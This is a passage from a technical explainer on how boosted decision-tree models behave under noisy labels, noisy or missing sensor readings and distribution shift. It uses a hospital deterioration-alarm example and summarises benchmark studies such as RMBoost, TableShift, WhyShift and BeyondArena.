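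Stopping early doesn't help, because a dataset of this kind exists for any fixed number of rounds. Capping the total size of the weights doesn't help either. But the theorem covers the worst case, with examples chosen to suit the loss and the noise rate, so it doesn't predict what will happen on hospital records. It also uses raw input values as base classifiers instead of trees. Long and Servedio ran experiments on a similar dataset with yes-or-no classifiers, but left the proof for that case open.

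### Stumps compared with deeper trees

In *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023) argue in reply that the linear model causes the failure, not the loss or boosting. Their longer preprint, *What killed the Convex Booster?* (2022), presents an algorithm that uses the same boosting procedure but can also build decision trees. On Long and Servedio's data, linear models did no better than chance whenever the small inputs were small enough, while decision trees made the best possible predictions with all four losses they tried.

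A tree tolerates random label flips well because each leaf has its own value. If a share p of the patients in a leaf deteriorate and random flips affect a share η of the labels, the recorded share is η + (1 − 2η)p. With 10% noise, 40% becomes 42%. As long as η is below one half, a minority never becomes a majority, so the leaf's prediction stays on the correct side of one half.

All four examples are positive, so a tree can classify them correctly with a single constant and no splits. Mansour and colleagues point out that their algorithm finds this constant in one step. The usual boosting libraries also start from a constant, so they would not fail on this dataset. Adding a mirror image of each example with a negative label would make the constant useless, but one stump that splits x1 at zero would still classify everything correctly.

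Even so, a sum of stumps is a linear model whose inputs are the stumps' outputs, and it can suffer from a similar compromise. Suppose that 80% of patients have neither warning sign, 10% have only fast breathing, 5% have only an oxygen drop, and 5% have both. Nobody breathes faster than 30 times a minute, and 10% of outcomes are recorded wrongly at random. With unlimited data and logistic loss, the patient alarm's probabilities of deterioration become:

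| Patients | True probability | Share in the noisy records | Sum of stumps trained on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sign | 0.069 | 0.155 | 0.154 |
| Only an oxygen drop | 0.198 | 0.258 | 0.283 |
| Only fast breathing | 0.250 | 0.300 | 0.312 |
| Both signs | 0.525 | 0.520 | 0.496 |

Trees of depth 2 can match the noisy records exactly, so the alarm still sounds for patients with both signs. Stumps must add the same amount to the log-odds for an oxygen drop whether or not breathing is fast. That fits the true log-odds, which rise by 1.2 in both cases. In the noisy records, however, the rise is 0.64 for patients who breathe slowly and 0.93 for those who breathe fast. The best single value is 0.77, which puts the predicted probability for patients with both signs just below one half, so the alarm does not sound. The change in probability is small and matters here only because this group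 was already close to the threshold.

Deeper trees have the opposite weakness. Mansour and colleagues assume that the training data cover every possible input, so their results do not address accuracy on new patients. With limited data, deep trees have small leaves. If all the patients in a leaf truly have the same outcome and 10% of labels are wrong, a leaf with one patient has a 10% chance of predicting the wrong outcome. With five patients, the majority label is wrong less than 1% of the time. A hospital that prefers stumps or an explainable boosting machine for readability should therefore also train a depth-2 model and examine the patients on whom the two models disagree. Mansour and colleagues suggest that people who keep a linear model because it is simple and interpretable may need to change the loss.

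Depth doesn't help if the errors mostly go in one direction. Hospital records may well contain more missed deteriorations than false ones. If staff record 20% of deteriorations as stable stays, every probability in the records is 20% too low. A true 0.525 becomes 0.42, so even a model that fits the records perfectly won't trigger an alarm set at 0.5. If the hospital knows the rate, it can lower the threshold to 0.4. It can estimate the rate by having clinicians recheck a sample of the stays recorded as stable.

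### A booster designed for wrong labels

*Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees* (Mazuelas and Álvarez, 2025) introduces RMBoost, which tries to minimise the worst-case error rate directly instead of minimising the loss. The worst case covers every population that resembles the training data, meaning that each candidate tree agrees with the outcomes as well as it does in training, to within 1/√n for n training cases (about 0.03 for 1,000 patients). RMBoost then looks for the combination of trees with the lowest worst-case error across these populations.

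This problem reduces to a linear program that maximises the average of yf minus a penalty on the tree weights, while keeping every score f between −½ and ½. Because of these limits, flipping one label changes the average by at most 1/n, however confident the model is about that patient. Mazuelas and Álvarez prove that, with enough data, uniform random flips do not raise RMBoost's error. For other kinds of noise, they give an upper bound that grows with the share of wrong labels.

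The paper compared nine boosting methods on eight datasets of 540 to 1,055 rows, using 100 random splits of each. One experiment flipped 10% or 20% of the training labels at random. The other, which the paper calls adversarial, flipped the labels that were easiest for a model trained on clean data to predict. The table covers six of the methods. Its second column averages the errors reported for the eight datasets, and the columns after it give the rise in error that the paper reports, in percentage points.

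| Method | Error with clean labels | Rise, 10% random | Rise, 20% random | Rise, 10% adversarial | Rise, 20% adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 18.3% | 3.9 | 8.8 | 8.1 | 16.4 |
| LogitBoost (logistic loss) | 18.7% | 3.3 | 7.5 | 6.9 | 16.7 |
| BrownBoost | 19.9% | 2.7 | 6.4 | 5.5 | 13.9 |
| Robust-GBDT | 21.3% | 2.8 | 3.8 | 5.8 | 13.3 |
| XGBoost with squared loss | 21.4% | 1.7 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 9.4 |
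| RMBoost | 17.9% | 1.7 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 10.8 |

RMBoost lost about half as much accuracy as AdaBoost under random noise. On clean labels, its mean error was slightly lower than AdaBoost's, although AdaBoost had the better average rank among the nine methods (2.4 against 3.3). The logistic loss was only a little more robust than the exponential loss, and no more robust under 20% adversarial noise.

A method whose error rises little with noise can still be less accurate than one whose error rises more. XGBoost with squared loss was among the least affected by noise, but it started about three points behind AdaBoost. It was still behind with 10% random noise and moved ahead only at 20%. All methods ran on default settings, so tuning might change the order. The comparison did not include XGBoost with its usual logistic loss.

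Some of the paper's detailed results do not match its summary. At 20% random noise, the summary gives a rise in error of 4.1 points for RMBoost and 3.8 for Robust-GBDT, but the errors on the eight datasets imply rises of 5.4 and 0.6. AdaBoost's figures agree, and its rise is well above both figures for RMBoost.

More training data helped against random label flips. Mazuelas and Álvarez also drew 5,000 training cases from each of three large datasets. With 20% random noise, error rose by two to four percentage points for AdaBoost, one for RMBoost, and five to eight for LogitBoost, so the logistic loss was the worse choice on these data. The extra cases gave much less protection against adversarial flips. With 20% adversarial noise, AdaBoost's error rose by 16 to 19 points. On the Higgs particle-physics data, it reached 50%, and RMBoost's reached 48%.

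During training, RMBoost also estimates its own error. The estimate was often close, but too low in some of the hardest cases. On the Susy data with 20% adversarial noise, the estimate was 33% and the actual error was 38%. The method has to solve a linear program in every round, which Mazuelas and Álvarez say scales poorly with the number of training cases.

### What simpler defences cost

A team can also keep its usual software and limit the influence of each label. Every such limit makes the model respond less to unusual patients whose labels are correct, so it can reduce accuracy when the labels are clean.

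Early stopping ends training before the trees begin to fit individual errors, but it also loses the rare patterns that later trees pick up. The stopping point is usually chosen using held-out cases, whose labels may also be wrong. With 10% uniform label noise, true error rates of 15% and 14% are measured as 22% and 21.2%. The better model still looks better, but the gap is smaller, so chance can more easily hide it. One-sided label errors can reverse the order of the two models.

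Subsampling trains each tree on a random part of the data. If each tree uses half the data, a wrong label is left out of the training data for about half of the trees, and so is a correctly labelled rare case. In a ward of 100 patients, five of whom have both signs, a typical tree would be trained on only two or three of those five.

Penalties on leaf values matter most for small leaves. Suppose a leaf contains one patient whose predicted probability is 0.95 but whose record wrongly lists a stable stay. By XGBoost's formula, the leaf value is −20 without a penalty and −0.91 with λ = 1. A correctly recorded exception would also get −0.91, so the model needs more such patients before its predictions for them change much.

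**Robust losses** go further. Cheamanunkul, Ettinger and Freund (2014) recommend non-convex losses in *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise*. Convexity makes a loss easy to minimise but leaves it open to Long and Servedio's result. One non-convex loss is the sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(yf)). A case at yf = −5 gets far more weight than a borderline case under the exponential loss, but only 0.03 times as much under the sigmoid. Such a case therefore has little effect on the model, even if its label is right.

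The theorem does not cover the convex "unhinged" loss, 1 − yf, because this loss never levels off. Flipping labels at rate η changes its average to 1 − (1 − 2η)yf, which has the same best classifier. However, the loss keeps falling as correct predictions become more confident, so easy cases can dominate training. Mazuelas and Álvarez note that losses of this kind can perform poorly even on clean data.

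Another approach is to find the wrong labels. Xie and colleagues describe a method that treats a case as suspect if the current tree does unusually badly on its nearest neighbours. This takes a neighbour search in every round, and the results depend on the number of neighbours. Their own method, GAdaBoost, first groups similar cases into clusters and then boosts on the clusters. They report better robustness than existing methods on some noisy datasets. Grouping can override a single wrong label, but it can also override a correct label that differs from its neighbours.

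### Readings near a threshold

Suppose a patient's true breathing rate R is 23.5, and the sensor adds random error with a standard deviation of 2 breaths per minute. The reading exceeds 24 about 40% of the time, which raises the alarm's score by 1.5. If her oxygen drop D is 5, the score goes from −1.4 to 0.1 and the alarm sounds. If D is 2, the score goes from −2.6 to −1.1 and the alarm stays off, but the displayed probability rises from 0.07 to 0.25.

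The chance of a false alarm falls quickly with distance from the threshold. For D = 5, it is 16% at a true rate of 22 and 2% at 20. The damage across a ward therefore depends on how many patients are near a threshold, which average accuracy on clean readings does not show.

The effect of sensor noise also depends on how steep the curve is. The alarm adds the whole 1.5 at one point, but a larger ensemble might spread the same rise over fifteen steps of 0.1, one every half breath from 20.5 to 27.5. Sensor noise would then move the score of a patient near 24 by about 0.4 (one standard deviation) instead of 0.7. Such an average doesn't measure the worst case, since a large ensemble can still have a steep jump somewhere.

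Repeated readings make an alarm more likely. If the alarm checks the patient with R = 23.5 and D = 5 every minute and the errors are independent, it has a 99% chance of sounding at least once in ten minutes. Averaging the ten readings reduces the standard deviation to 0.63 and the chance of an alarm at the end of that period to 21%, but the average reacts more slowly to real changes. If her breathing rate suddenly went from 20 to 32, a ten-minute average would take four minutes to exceed 24 and nine to exceed 30.

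Averaging readings can make things worse if the sensor has a constant error. With a sensor that also reads 1 breath too high, a single reading exceeds 24 in 60% of cases, and the average of ten readings exceeds it in 79%.

Another option is to average the alarm's score over plausible readings. Adding random errors with a standard deviation of 2 to each reading and averaging the resulting scores turns the steps into smooth slopes, but it also moves the point at which the alarm sounds. For D = 5, the averaged score reaches zero at a reading of about 26.6 instead of 24, so the hospital would miss some patients it used to catch unless it reset the threshold. Training on readings with realistic noise is safer than adding this step to a finished model, because boosting then fits the curve to the kind of readings the alarm will receive.

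### Missing readings

A missing reading can have a larger effect than a noisy one. For a patient with R = 32 and no oxygen reading, the alarm depends on which branch the stump on D uses for missing values. The "no" branch gives a score of −0.2 and no alarm, and the "yes" branch gives 1.0 and an alarm. Weighting the two branches by their shares on the earlier ward, where 10% of patients had a drop above 4 points, gives a score of −0.08, just short of an alarm.

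On that ward of 100, the alarm sounds for the five patients who have both signs. If all oxygen readings were missing, using the "no" branch for missing readings would silence every alarm, and using the "yes" branch would set off 15, one for each patient with fast breathing. If 10% of the readings were missing at random, the "no" branch would lose one alarm in ten, while the "yes" branch would add one false alarm for every five real ones.

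XGBoost learns its default branches from the training data, so how it treats a missing value depends on why values were missing there. If doctors tended to skip a measurement in healthier patients, as in the intensive-care data of Chang and colleagues, the model can learn that a missing value means low risk. That would be dangerous if a sensor later came off a very sick patient. Filling in the average reading would also make that patient look low-risk, because the average oxygen drop is likely to be below 4.

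The hospital can instead record "no reading" as a separate input and make a lost signal trigger its own warning. The extra input lets the model distinguish a missing value from a normal one. The model can still learn the wrong meaning for missing values from old records, but the warning works regardless of what the model has learned.

### A noise test for the builder

A team can measure most of these effects on its own model with a few days of computing. The steps below use the patient alarm as an example.

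1. Set aside test patients whose outcomes clinicians have rechecked. Without clean test labels, errors in the records get mixed up with errors in the predictions.
2. Flip 5%, 10% and 20% of the training labels at random, and retrain several times at each level. Repeat this with flips only from "deteriorated" to "stable", and then with flips of the labels that the original model finds easiest.
3. Run the same flips with stumps, with trees of depth 2 and 4, and with each defence under consideration. Include runs without added noise, since these show what a defence costs.
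4. Estimate each sensor's random error from repeated readings of stable patients. Add errors of that size to the test inputs many times, and count how often each patient's alarm changes. Then add a constant error as well.
5. Delete oxygen readings from the test data, first at random and then mainly from patients with fast breathing. Compare the alarms with those from the complete data.

At every step, the team should record missed deteriorations and false alarms separately, because the overall error can stay flat while one rises and the other falls. The team should also decide in advance how large an increase it will accept.

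The flips come on top of any errors already in the records. If 5% of the labels are wrong to begin with, the run without added flips is not a clean baseline, and flipping 10% of the labels at random leaves about 14% wrong, not 15%, because some flips correct an error.

One train-test split is rarely enough to measure the damage from noise. In the experiments of Mazuelas and Álvarez, AdaBoost's error on the German credit data rose from 24% to 30% with 10% random noise, but results varied between splits with a standard deviation of 4.2 points. A team that ran the test only once on a similar amount of data could see almost no rise, or twice the true one. When comparing models, using the same splits and the same flipped labels for each removes part of this variation.

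## Measuring accuracy outside the training distribution

A noise test changes the readings but not the patient population. If the hospital moves the alarm to another ward, or uses it for three years without retraining, the patients will differ from those in the training data. The alarm may then be less accurate even when every reading is correct.

### Flat extrapolation

The patient alarm's highest threshold for the breathing rate R is 30, so it treats all rates above 30 alike. A patient with an oxygen drop D of 5 scores 1.0 at R = 32 and also at R = 600, which can only be a faulty reading. All ensembles of ordinary trees show this flat extrapolation because each feature has a finite number of thresholds, and beyond the last one the output no longer depends on that feature.

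A linear model adds the same amount to its score for every extra breath. Suppose a linear alarm computes its log-odds score as −7.4 + 0.2R + 0.4D. It matches the boosted alarm at R = 32 and D = 5, but their scores differ widely at extreme readings. Probabilities are in brackets.

| Reading | Boosted alarm | Linear alarm |
|---|---|---|
| R = 32, D = 5 | 1.0 (0.73) | 1.0 (0.73) |
| R = 600, D = 5 | 1.0 (0.73) | 114.6 (1.00) |
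| R = 600, D = 2 | −0.2 (0.45) | 113.4 (1.00) |
| R = 45, D = 2 | −0.2 (0.45) | 2.4 (0.92) |
| R = 0, D = 2 | −2.6 (0.07) | −6.6 (0.001) |

Flat extrapolation prevents a false alarm at R = 600 and D = 2, because one absurd reading cannot outweigh a normal oxygen level. At R = 600 and D = 5 it hides the fault, because a probability of 0.73 looks ordinary, whereas anyone who saw the linear alarm's score of 114.6 would know that something had broken.

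A reading of 45 breaths per minute may be real. If risk keeps rising above 30, the linear alarm correctly sounds and the boosted alarm misses a very sick patient. The boosted alarm is more accurate if risk levels off instead. If the training data contain almost nobody who breathes that fast, we can't use them to tell which is true.

Both alarms fail when the respiratory rate R is 0, a reading that means either the sensor has detached or the patient has stopped breathing. The boosted alarm gives a patient who has stopped breathing the same score as one at a healthy 16 breaths per minute. The hospital therefore needs a range check, separate from the model, that rejects impossible readings and sends its own warning for dangerous ones.

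Calendar dates cause a similar problem. If the alarm used the date as an input, every future month would fall beyond the last threshold, and the alarm would treat it like the end of the training period.

### Choosing what to hold out

With hospital data, a random test split hides most of the accuracy lost under distribution shift, because the test patients come from the same wards and months as the training patients. *Beyond IID* (2026), which introduces a benchmark called BeyondArena, recommends choosing the split to match the intended use. An investigator looking for fraud among past transactions can use a random split, but someone who wants to block fraud in new transactions should train the model on older transactions and test it on later ones.

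For an alarm that will stay on the same ward, the hospital can train on all records up to a cut-off date and test on the next three months, then repeat this with earlier cut-off dates. If it plans to use the alarm on other wards, it should hold out whole wards for testing. In either case, a patient's repeated stays shouldn't appear in both the training and test sets unless the alarm will also be used for returning patients.

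The choice of split can change which model looks best. BeyondArena tried random splits on two datasets that called for splits by group. The resulting model rankings had Kendall correlations of only 0.49 and 0.60 with the rankings from the correct splits (1 means the same order).

The hospital should report accuracy on two test sets, one from the training population and one from the new population, and neither should contain training cases. The difference between the two accuracies is the shift gap. The hospital should also report the accuracy of a constant guess on each set, because a change in the outcome frequency alone can produce a large gap. For example, an alarm that never sounds is right for 88% of patients on a ward where 12% deteriorate, but for only 70% in a flu winter when 30% do.

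### Boosted trees on TableShift

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, compared 19 methods on 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks. They tuned each method using only data from the training population. Average accuracy across the tasks fell from 85.0% to 75.7% for XGBoost, from 84.3% to 75.7% for LightGBM, and from 85.2% to 77.7% for CatBoost. The table shows accuracy before and after the shift for nine tasks. The constant guess is the outcome that was more common before the shift.

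| Task, and what differs in the new population | Constant guess | XGBoost | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in ASSISTments, school | 69.5 → 43.7 | 93.0 → 59.1 | 94.3 → 58.4 |
| Loan repayment (HELOC), outside risk rating | 74.5 → 43.1 | 74.5 → 43.1 | 72.7 → 58.2 |
| Public health insurance, disability status | 77.6 → 36.4 | 80.5 → 66.1 | 81.4 → 69.0 |
| Low college completion, type of institution | 87.3 → 68.9 | 94.2 → 83.0 | 95.7 → 88.5 |
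| Hypertension, body mass index | 59.8 → 41.6 | 67.1 → 58.8 | 67.0 → 59.9 |
| Sepsis, length of stay | 98.8 → 92.5 | 98.8 → 92.5 | 98.8 → 92.5 |
| Lead in children's blood, poverty | 97.1 → 92.0 | 97.1 → 92.0 | 97.1 → 92.0 |
| Unemployment, education | 96.6 → 94.8 | 97.3 → 96.1 | 97.3 → 96.2 |
| High income, region | 67.9 → 60.2 | 82.1 → 79.2 | 83.2 → 81.4 |

On the sepsis and lead poisoning tasks, both models match the constant guess's accuracy to a tenth of a point, so they probably flagged almost nobody in either population. If so, their accuracy fell by 5 to 6 points only because both conditions were more common after the shift. XGBoost also matches the constant guess on the loan task, and about half of CatBoost's average advantage over XGBoost after the shift comes from that task.

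On the health insurance task, XGBoost's accuracy fell 14 points while the constant guess's fell 41, so the trees had learned something that carried over to the new population. The ASSISTments results are harder to interpret. Padi and colleagues found leaked answers in records from the same platform, so the 93% accuracy in familiar schools may partly come from features that reveal answers there. Accuracy in new schools was also measured on only 1,906 answers.

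Gardner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between accuracy before and after the shift, across all tasks and methods. The size of the gap between the two accuracies had a correlation of 0.71 with the change in outcome frequency. Accuracy before the shift and the change in outcome frequency together explained 99% of the variation in accuracy after the shift. This is unsurprising, since these two numbers exactly determine the accuracy after the shift of a model that always guesses the same outcome.

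AUC depends only on how a model ranks positive cases against negative ones, so a pure label shift leaves it unchanged. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) reports AUC gaps of only 0.003 to 0.060 for other kinds of models on three TableShift tasks, including the loan task. XGBoost's accuracy on the loan task fell by 31 points. The models differ, but the contrast suggests that much of XGBoost's accuracy loss on this task comes from the threshold it uses to separate positive from negative predictions.

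Gardner and colleagues selected TableShift tasks and splits on which tuned boosted trees showed a clear gap, so the gaps are not typical of those in new populations. This selection also disadvantages boosted trees in comparisons of gaps across methods.

### Methods built for robustness

Several of the 19 methods try to reduce the gap during training. Group DRO, for example, trains a neural network to lower its loss on whichever group of training cases currently has the highest loss. Gardner and colleagues report that such methods can shrink the gap but reduce accuracy in the training population. On the ten tasks whose training data contain several groups, the gap averaged 4.1 points for Group DRO and 7.4 for XGBoost.

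However, these averages cover different tasks. XGBoost's includes ASSISTments, where it lost 34 points, and Group DRO's does not, because training it on more than 700 schools was impractical. On the nine tasks where both were tested, XGBoost fell from 84.9% to 80.5% and Group DRO from 83.2% to 79.1%, so they lost almost the same amount. CatBoost did better than either, falling from 85.3% to 81.8%. An ordinary neural network without Group DRO fell from 83.5% to 79.5%. The other methods designed to generalise to new groups lost at least 4.6 points on these tasks. Robust training mostly lowered accuracy without reducing the gap, so the evidence for a trade-off is weak.

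### Separating a new mix of patients from a new link to outcomes

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023), Liu, Wang and colleagues asked how much of a drop in accuracy comes from different inputs and how much from concept shift. Their benchmark, WhyShift, contains five datasets on economics and traffic, and they trained more than 86,000 model configurations.

The DISDE method compares outcomes on a mix of cases that both the old and new populations contain. A kind of case with share p in the old population and q in the new one gets a weight proportional to pq/(p + q), which is small if either share is small. The shares are hard to estimate when there are many features, so DISDE trains a classifier to tell the two populations apart and computes the weights from its predictions.

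Suppose the hospital moves the patient alarm from the earlier ward of 100 patients to a lung ward that gives extra oxygen early. Among patients with an oxygen drop but normal breathing, 60% deteriorate in the lung ward, compared with 20% in the earlier ward. The alarm stays silent for these patients, so its accuracy on them falls from 80% to 40%.

| Patients | Share, old ward | Share, lung ward | Share, common mix | Alarm right, old ward | Alarm right, lung ward |
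|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sign | 80% | 40% | 68% | 93% | 93% |
| Only fast breathing | 10% | 10% | 13% | 75% | 75% |
| Only an oxygen drop | 5% | 10% | 8% | 80% | 40% |
| Both signs | 5% | 40% | 11% | 60% | 60% |

Overall accuracy falls 16.2 points, from 88.9% on the old ward to 72.7% on the lung ward. On the common mix of patients, it is 85.9% with the old ward's outcomes and 82.5% with the lung ward's. The 3.4 points between these two figures come from concept shift, and the other 12.8 points of the drop come from the new mix of patients. The hospital needs outcomes from the lung ward to calculate this split.

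The next table shows XGBoost's results in the seven settings that Liu, Wang and colleagues selected for close study. The last column is the R² of a straight line that predicts a model's accuracy after the shift from its accuracy before it, across all the model configurations in that setting. An R² of 1 means a perfect fit.

| Prediction and shift | Accuracy lost, points | Part due to concept shift | R² |
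|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Change of address, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Long taxi rides, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public insurance, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Severe accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public insurance, New York 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

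The researchers built the last setting artificially to produce a covariate shift. Accuracy dropped by more than 8 points in 169 pairs of populations, and concept shift caused more than half of the drop in 87% of those pairs (the study's introduction gives 80%). The researchers think missing features are the main reason for concept shift, because an unrecorded cause of the outcome can differ between places. Tree ensembles were among the most accurate models after the shift in six of the seven settings, but they lost about as much accuracy as the other models. Their advantage seems to come from fitting the original population better.

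TableShift seems to point to label shift instead, but the two benchmarks define the shifts differently. In a flu winter, patients are more likely to deteriorate than patients with the same readings at other times, so a pure label shift also changes P(Y|X). DISDE has only two categories and counts this change as concept shift. Gardner and colleagues found no clear link between the gap and concept shift, but they measured concept shift by comparing a network's internal activations on inputs from the two populations. This measure uses no outcomes from the new population, so it can't detect a change in how outcomes relate to inputs.

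The low R² values also limit what a team can conclude from TableShift's linear trend. The trend pools 15 tasks of very different difficulty, so it exists partly because easy tasks tend to stay easy under shift. But a team chooses among models for a single task, and concept shift may change which model is best for that task.

Differences between demographic groups within one population can be much milder. In *Subgroup Robustness Grows on Trees* (2022), Gardner, Popović and Schmidt proposed tree ensembles as a strong baseline for accuracy across such groups. Using five datasets common in this research, Liu, Wang and colleagues trained XGBoost on the largest group, such as white men, and tested it on the smallest, such as non-white women.

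They then calculated the relative regret, which is the percentage by which the error exceeds the lowest error a model could reach on the smaller group. For example, if the error is 22% and the lowest possible is 20%, the relative regret is 10%. The relative regret was small on all five datasets, so the link between inputs and outcomes was much the same in both groups. Good accuracy across patient groups in one hospital is therefore weak evidence that the alarm will work in another.

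### Missing columns

A new ward may not record some of the features. In *TabFSBench*, Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2025) removed columns from the test data of 12 datasets and filled each one with its average in the training data, or with the most common value if it was a category. The table shows the average relative change in accuracy on the four datasets with yes-or-no outcomes.

| Columns missing | LightGBM | XGBoost | CatBoost | Simple neural network |
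|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −6.5% | −7.6% | −3.5% | −2.4% |
| 40% | −19.2% | −21.8% | −10.5% | −6.2% |
| 60% | −24.9% | −26.1% | −15.5% | −10.7% |
| 80% | −31.0% | −32.8% | −23.8% | −18.5% |

The neural network lost less accuracy than CatBoost but was less accurate to begin with. With 20% of the columns missing, CatBoost was still the most accurate of 24 models. XGBoost ranked third with all columns present, 13th with 20% missing and 23rd with 40% missing.

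Filling a column with one value sends every case the same way at each split on that feature. Losses in accuracy were larger when the filled feature was more strongly correlated with the outcome. The experiment did not use XGBoost's own branches for missing values.

Cheng and colleagues also trained models on data without the missing columns, and these did better than models that relied on filled-in values. A hospital that expects to lose oxygen readings on some wards could therefore keep a second alarm, trained without those readings, and switch to it when they are unavailable.

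### Boosted trees and tabular foundation models

Tabular foundation models are neural networks trained in advance on a large number of tables, many of them synthetic. To predict on a new table, they take its labelled rows as part of their input, usually without further training. TabPFN is the best-known family. Loza and colleagues tested nine of these models and found no special resistance to shift. Models that were more accurate in the original population also tended to be more accurate in the new one. The comparison did not include boosted trees.

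BeyondArena, a comparison from June 2026, tested foundation models, tuned boosted trees and ordinary neural networks on 142 datasets with random, time-based or group-based splits. Foundation models did best on random splits and small datasets, and were competitive on time-based splits with up to 100,000 training rows. Tuned boosted trees and ordinary neural networks did better on larger datasets and on group-based splits.

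On the full benchmark, the foundation models also trailed the older methods on time-based splits, but dataset size seems to explain this. Of the datasets with time-based splits, 57% had more than 100,000 rows, compared with 8% of the others. When several dataset properties were analyzed together, only large size and splits by group clearly worsened the best foundation model's rank. A foundation model is therefore worth testing for a hospital with a few thousand stays if the alarm will be used on the same ward, but the case is weaker if it has to work in hospitals that weren't in its training data.

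Four members of the BeyondArena team work at Prior Labs, a company that develops tabular foundation models. Some of the results are unfavourable to the company's products, but the team says the way it prepared the grouped data put TabPFN-2.6 at a disadvantage. The team tried only 25 random settings for each older method, so boosted trees might improve with more tuning.

*Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data* (2025) compares models on TabReD, a benchmark with time-based splits. Boosted trees and other ensembles performed strongly on it without any adjustment for time. Most of the neural networks improved when they received the time as an extra input. A more elaborate adjustment improved a simple network's performance by 2.09% and the others' by less.

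None of these comparisons includes the version of TabPFN that its developers designed for drift over time, so they don't show whether it would beat boosted trees. The models also change quickly. *Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) cites a September 2026 report on TabPFN-3.5, which is newer than any version in BeyondArena.

Foundation models can also be demanding to run, whereas the patient alarm needs only three comparisons and a sum. Loza and colleagues had to reduce the training data for one foundation model, LimiX, on a graphics card with 47 GB of memory, although the table had only 11,807 rows and 17 features.

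### Stumps and deeper trees under shift

TableShift, WhyShift, TabFSBench and BeyondArena do not show whether stumps or EBMs lose more accuracy under shift than deeper trees, because none of them includes an EBM or reports stumps separately.

Suppose no patient in the training ward has both fast breathing and an oxygen drop. The probability of deterioration is 0.07 with neither sign, 0.25 with only fast breathing, and 0.20 with only an oxygen drop. Boosted stumps add the two effects on the log-odds scale and predict 0.52 for a new patient with both signs.

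If a depth-2 tree tests breathing first, a second split on oxygen cannot separate the fast breathers, because none of them has an oxygen drop, so the tree predicts 0.25 for the new patient. If it tests oxygen first, it predicts 0.20. The stumps' prediction is right if the two effects are additive on the log-odds scale. If both signs come from one mild cause and their effects are not additive, the deeper tree's prediction is closer.

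A team can compare tree depths on its own data by training stumps, an EBM and deeper trees on the same records and testing them all on one held-out ward. Feature combinations that are rare in training deserve particular attention.

### Remedies for a new mix of patients

Reweighting is meant to correct for covariate shift by making the training data resemble the new population. Each training case gets the weight q/p, where q is the share of such cases in the new population and p is their share in the old one. In the move to the lung ward, patients with both signs get a weight of 8 and patients with neither sign get a weight of 0.5.

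Reweighting increases random error. The usual formula for the effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. By this formula, 1,000 patients from the old ward provide about as much information as 270 would without weights. Reweighting also adds little if the model already fits each kind of patient well, and it cannot help with kinds of patients who never appeared in training.

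Liu, Wang and colleagues tested several methods that rebalance groups or outcomes, using XGBoost as the underlying model, and found no clear improvement over plain XGBoost. Most of their shifts involved concept shift, which no reweighting of old outcomes can correct. That includes q/p weights, although the study did not test them directly.

A monotonicity constraint can stop the score from falling where the training data are thin, as it did for shallow groundwater at Christchurch. The constraint uses outside knowledge, so it helps only if the direction of the effect also holds in the new population. It does not change flat extrapolation, because a constant score already satisfies it.

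LightGBM has an option for linear leaves, which replace the single number in a leaf with a linear formula. If the leaf for R above 30 added 0.2 for every breath above 32, a patient with R = 45 and D = 2 would score 2.4 and set off the alarm. But a reading of 600 would add 113.6, so the model would no longer be protected against absurd values. The hospital could limit R to 60 before it reaches the model, but the model would still rely on a slope learned from very few patients.

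More varied training data address the problem more directly, because the trees can then place thresholds in ranges that previously had no cases. Data from several wards help if they include the kinds of patients the new ward will have. Adding ten more wards would not train the alarm for a rate of 45 breaths per minute if none of their patients exceeded 35.

A team can also train a model against hypothetical shifts. *Learning Optimal Classification Trees Robust to Distribution Shifts* (Justin, Aghaei and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for finding the tree that classifies the most training cases correctly after the worst permitted change to their inputs. Across several datasets, accuracy under the worst shift rose by up to 12.48%, and average accuracy by up to 4.85%. The method trains single trees on whole-number or categorical features, so the gains may not carry over to boosting.

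### Remedies for new outcome frequencies and new links

Under label shift, the hospital can estimate the new intercept before it knows the new outcomes. On the old ward, the alarm sounds for 25% of patients who deteriorate and 2.3% of those who don't. If it now sounds for 9.1% of all patients, the share r who will deteriorate satisfies 0.25r + 0.023(1 − r) = 0.091, which gives r = 0.30. The hospital can then raise every score by 1.15, as in the flu winter. But a new mix of patients or a faulty sensor could also cause more alarms, and the calculation would then be wrong.

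Correcting for concept shift requires new outcome data, a missing feature, or both. Liu, Wang and colleagues examined where the relationship between features and outcome differed between California and Puerto Rico. They trained one XGBoost model on each population, weighted towards the mix of features the two populations share, and used a shallow tree to describe where the models disagreed most. The disagreement was largest for university graduates in fields such as management, business and education. Adding 250 people from this group to the training data improved accuracy more than adding 250 random people from Puerto Rico.

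Researchers suspected that language was the missing cause, and adding English proficiency to the features shrank the drop in accuracy from 10.3 points to 2.1. The same feature made no noticeable difference for a move from California to South Dakota, so a team has to find out what differs in its own new population. A small validation set from the new population also helped the researchers choose better settings for tree ensembles.

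Scheduled retraining can adapt a model to any of the three shifts, but only as fast as the training data change. Suppose the lung ward started giving early oxygen one month ago, which raised the risk for patients with only an oxygen drop from 0.20 to 0.60. Retraining on the last twelve months moves the prediction to about 0.23, because only one month in twelve reflects the new treatment. Retraining on the last three months moves it to about 0.33, but uses only a quarter as many patients, which makes rare groups harder to learn.

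Retraining can also make the alarm less accurate if staff act on its warnings. When nurses respond quickly and prevent a deterioration, the record shows fast breathing and a large oxygen drop but no deterioration. An alarm retrained on many such records would rate these signs as low risk and stop warning about them. The hospital therefore needs to record what staff did after each alarm, and to exclude or separately examine the patients whose treatment changed because of it.

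## Checking explanations after the data have shifted

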